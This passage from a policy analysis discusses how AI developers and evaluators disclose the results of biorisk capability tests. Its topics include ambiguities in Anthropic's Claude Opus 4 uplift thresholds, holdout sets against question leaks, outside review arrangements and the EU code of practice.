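The reasoning makes sense for a single result, but if every developer follows it, readers will learn to take a brief report as a sign of an alarming result. A developer with an alarming result then has a reason to publish more than it should, or to leave the test out altogether. Developers could avoid this by deciding before the test which details they will publish whatever the result. OpenAI could, for instance, commit to releasing a verdict, the hours spent and a comparison with the previous model every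 time it repeats the exercise.

The exercise also casts doubt on the assumption that weak results are safe to publish, because a model that is bad at inventing threats on average can still produce one dangerous idea. OpenAI was therefore right to be careful with the transcripts, even though the verdict was reassuring.

### The missing details of the Claude Opus 4 trial

Secrecy about harmless details is harder to defend. Ho and Berg's best example is the missing maximum score in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial.

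People with only the web scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported these results as uplifts of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had concluded in its threat analysis that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

Starting from a score of 25%, a 2.8-fold uplift gives 70% and a 5-fold uplift gives 125%. Unless the scale ran past 100%, no model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper threshold.

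Anthropic also gave the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this meant a gain of 80 percentage points, it would require a score of 105%, which has the same problem. Ho and Berg suggest another formula. With *a* for the average score with AI and *c* for the average without it,

raw uplift = (*a* − *c*) / *a* = 1 − *c*/*a*.

When *a* is five times *c*, this gives 1 − 1/5, or exactly 0.8, whatever the baseline. Their guess is therefore very likely right. If so, the two figures are the same threshold written in two ways, and the second does not help explain the first.

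Anthropic seems to have worked out the threshold for real attempts and then adopted a similar one for the written trial, which may explain the puzzle. A fivefold increase could raise a real attempt's chance of success from 1% to 5%, but it would raise a test score of 25% to an impossible 125%. Anthropic could confirm or correct this in a sentence without revealing anything about biology.

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. Anthropic also did not say what kind of margin it meant by the plus or minus 13 points on the scores for Opus 4 and the web-only group, so readers can't tell whether that judgment was cautious or simply necessary.

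Suppose there were nine people in each group. If 13 points is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores varied, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the lower threshold but not the upper one. If 13 points is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.6, so the result could be anything from a slight hindrance to an uplift well above the upper threshold. Readers would know which is correct if the system card had labelled the figure "standard deviation" or "standard error".

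The scoring rubric is a harder case. Deloitte updated it between rounds of testing, and under the new version an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53. Outsiders cannot tell how much the update affected the results, but the effect could have been large. If a fifth of the marks went to easy items that everyone got right, and everyone earned the same percentage of the remaining marks as before, the web-only score would rise from 25% to 40% and the Opus 4 score from 63% to about 70%. The uplift would fall from 2.5 to less than 1.8 with the same people and the same model.

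Publishing the rubric would reveal which steps specialists consider important, so Anthropic had good reason to keep it private. It could still have published the maximum score, the number of items and how closely the graders agreed. Anthropic disclosed that every participant had at least one critical failure, without saying what the failures were. This detail was safe to publish and useful, because someone who saw only the 63% might think the plans were nearly complete.

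Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) supports a norm of publishing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's system card also gave far more detail than most. Ho and Berg found that in mid-2025 no evaluation from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had its own clear threshold. OpenAI has since published thresholds and expert scores for most of its biology tests, which suggests that these numbers never needed to be secret.

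Omissions can also hide mistakes or misconduct. STREAM cites Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Neither case shows that AI companies are doing anything similar. Independent researchers caught Volkswagen by buying or borrowing its cars and measuring the exhaust on the road. Outsiders can't test a leading AI model this way, because companies do not sell the version without safeguards. They therefore depend more on published details than they would in the car industry.

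### Private questions and harmless stand-ins

Private questions can still leak once an evaluator shares them with developers. To detect leaks, SecureBio keeps part of each test as a holdout set that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the holdout set, the shared ones may have leaked. SecureBio also puts unique strings of text in its files so that copies are easier to find online, and it does not give developers the answers to its private tests.

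Holdout sets are best at detecting large leaks. If a model scored 60% on 322 shared questions, it would have to score about 14 points lower on 60 holdout questions for the difference to be statistically significant. A smaller leak could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the two scores also doesn't test whether the questions are good, since the same people wrote both sets.

Harmless stand-in tasks avoid the most serious information hazard. SecureBio wrote "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms, as a rough substitute for questions about new weapons. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41. SecureBio had no human baseline yet, but its researchers expected experts to score about 10%.

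Anthropic found the results hard to interpret. It expected that a model that did badly on these questions would be unable to help invent a weapon, but it did not know what score would be worrying. The problem arises because the questions use harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. Evaluators have to show that skill with the harmless organisms carries over to the dangerous ones, and they can hardly publish an experiment that proves it. The simulated laboratory project that OpenAI commissioned has the same weakness.

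Developers who use stand-ins should be able to publish more about them. If a task is harmless, a developer who withholds it should give a better reason than information hazards, such as preventing contamination. But the explanation of why a particular stand-in resembles a particular threat may be sensitive even when the task is not.

### Showing the details to a few people

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, a developer can show it to a competent independent organisation instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* does not mark a report down for leaving out sensitive information if the report confirms that an outside party, such as a government AI institute, has seen the information and includes a statement from that party.

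The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewer states. Readers learn almost nothing from "We have reviewed the results." It would be more useful for the reviewer to say whether the developer set its threshold before seeing the score, whether other specialists checked the answer key, and whether the missing details would change the conclusion. SecureBio has a rule for its own reports that covers the last point. When it removes something, it says whether the removal materially affects its findings.

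SecureBio also has rules about what can be removed from its reports. Developers see the reports before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not results that look bad for them. To decide what counts as an information hazard, SecureBio consults outside experts or checks whether the material falls within the part of *BioTIER* that models should refuse to discuss. This makes its decisions more consistent than case-by-case judgement. However, SecureBio wrote *BioTIER*, so the standard is not fully independent of the people applying it.

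Under BioTIER's access policy, developers can use its prompts to test models before release, and members of the biosecurity community need additional vetting for the riskiest material. Everyone else can see a public tracker of how often models refuse. This division is sensible for a test of refusals, because readers comparing models need the refusal rates much more than the prompts.

Other evaluators may have less freedom to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes arrangements that vary widely:

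- Some evaluators can publish without approval, but only about tests they run on the released model.
- Evaluators who test a model before release may sign a confidentiality agreement and need the company's approval to publish.
- In some cases the company writes its own summary and asks the evaluator to check the facts.
- OpenAI publishes agreed excerpts in its system cards and has the final say over them.

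These arrangements make a separate report valuable. SecureBio publishes its own alongside the developer's, partly so that nobody can take its findings out of context. In its GPT-5.5 report, for example, SecureBio stated that it had access from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and that the filters for biological content were off, so readers know the filters did not lower the scores.

Every additional person with access is also a security risk. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of evaluator access with the risks they create, though it describes its list as not exhaustive. Co-author Louise Marie Hurel says that the risks of such access, including theft and spying by states, "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.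 Outside evaluation can still be worthwhile, but an evaluator that holds hazardous questions and an unrestricted model needs security close to the developer's own, which small nonprofits may struggle to afford.

Sharing among companies is easier to arrange because they already have a common organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, through which the major developers get the virology test. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes the forum's plans to share tools that are too sensitive to release and to try sharing information with companies outside the group. This should spread good tests more widely, but it doesn't help members of the public who doubt the companies' conclusions.

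### Review before publication

Researchers can also ask specialists to review a whole study before it appears. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the laboratory trial and authorised its release. The Frontier Model Forum similarly promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that specialists will carefully review its work before it appears there.

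The resulting report was very open, and Active Site published its methods, pass marks and many secondary results. The Forum's 2025 guidance had recommended keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private, yet the Forum helped fund this trial and had a seat on its board. Expert review can evidently lead to more openness than a general rule would, because reviewers can read the actual text instead of guessing what a typical study might contain.

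The Forum's seat is also a conflict of interest, since its members include the companies whose models were being tested. The other funder, Sentinel Bio, had a seat as well. Active Site disclosed both seats and said that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The main measure was also publicly registered before the trial began, so a board that wanted to hide an awkward result would have had to suppress the whole study or explain why the measure was missing.

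This board also had a fairly easy decision, because the trial found no significant benefit from AI and publishing it was unlikely to encourage misuse. If AI had tripled the success rate, the same methods section would have described an approach shown to work, and the board might have wanted to remove much more. Researchers planning a new trial could agree with their board in advance on what they will publish regardless of the outcome, such as the success rates and the number of participants.

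### Governments and the EU code

Governments sometimes impose tighter secrecy than companies do. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons evaluates Claude for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The agency gives Anthropic only general measures and guidance, not the full details. That may be appropriate for classified information, but it means the developer has to act on conclusions it cannot check.

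The UK AI Security Institute instead published results for five models in May 2024 without naming them. Readers could see roughly what leading models could do without learning which one to misuse. But unnamed results put no pressure on any particular company to improve.

The Frontier Model Forum would keep a specific weakness in a model private until the developer has fixed it, or until a set period such as 12 months has passed. This is common practice in computer security, but if people have already downloaded the model, the weakness might still be unfixed when it is published at the end of that period.

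In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most capable models, and its drafters assumed it would affect only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories report their safety measures to the EU's AI Office, which must keep the information confidential under Article 78 of the Act. When companies share information with others, such as outside researchers, the code calls for "proportionate protection of sensitive information".

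The code also says that a company's documents and reports should be more detailed when the risk is higher. This is compatible with the Forum's advice, under which an alarming result is a reason to publish less, because the two are mostly about different readers. The regulator should learn more about a model as it becomes more dangerous, even though the public may have to learn less.

That arrangement relies heavily on the regulator. The code's drafters warned that the AI Office had talented staff but not many of them, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. Without enough specialists to read the confidential reports, details that companies withhold from the public might get no serious outside check.
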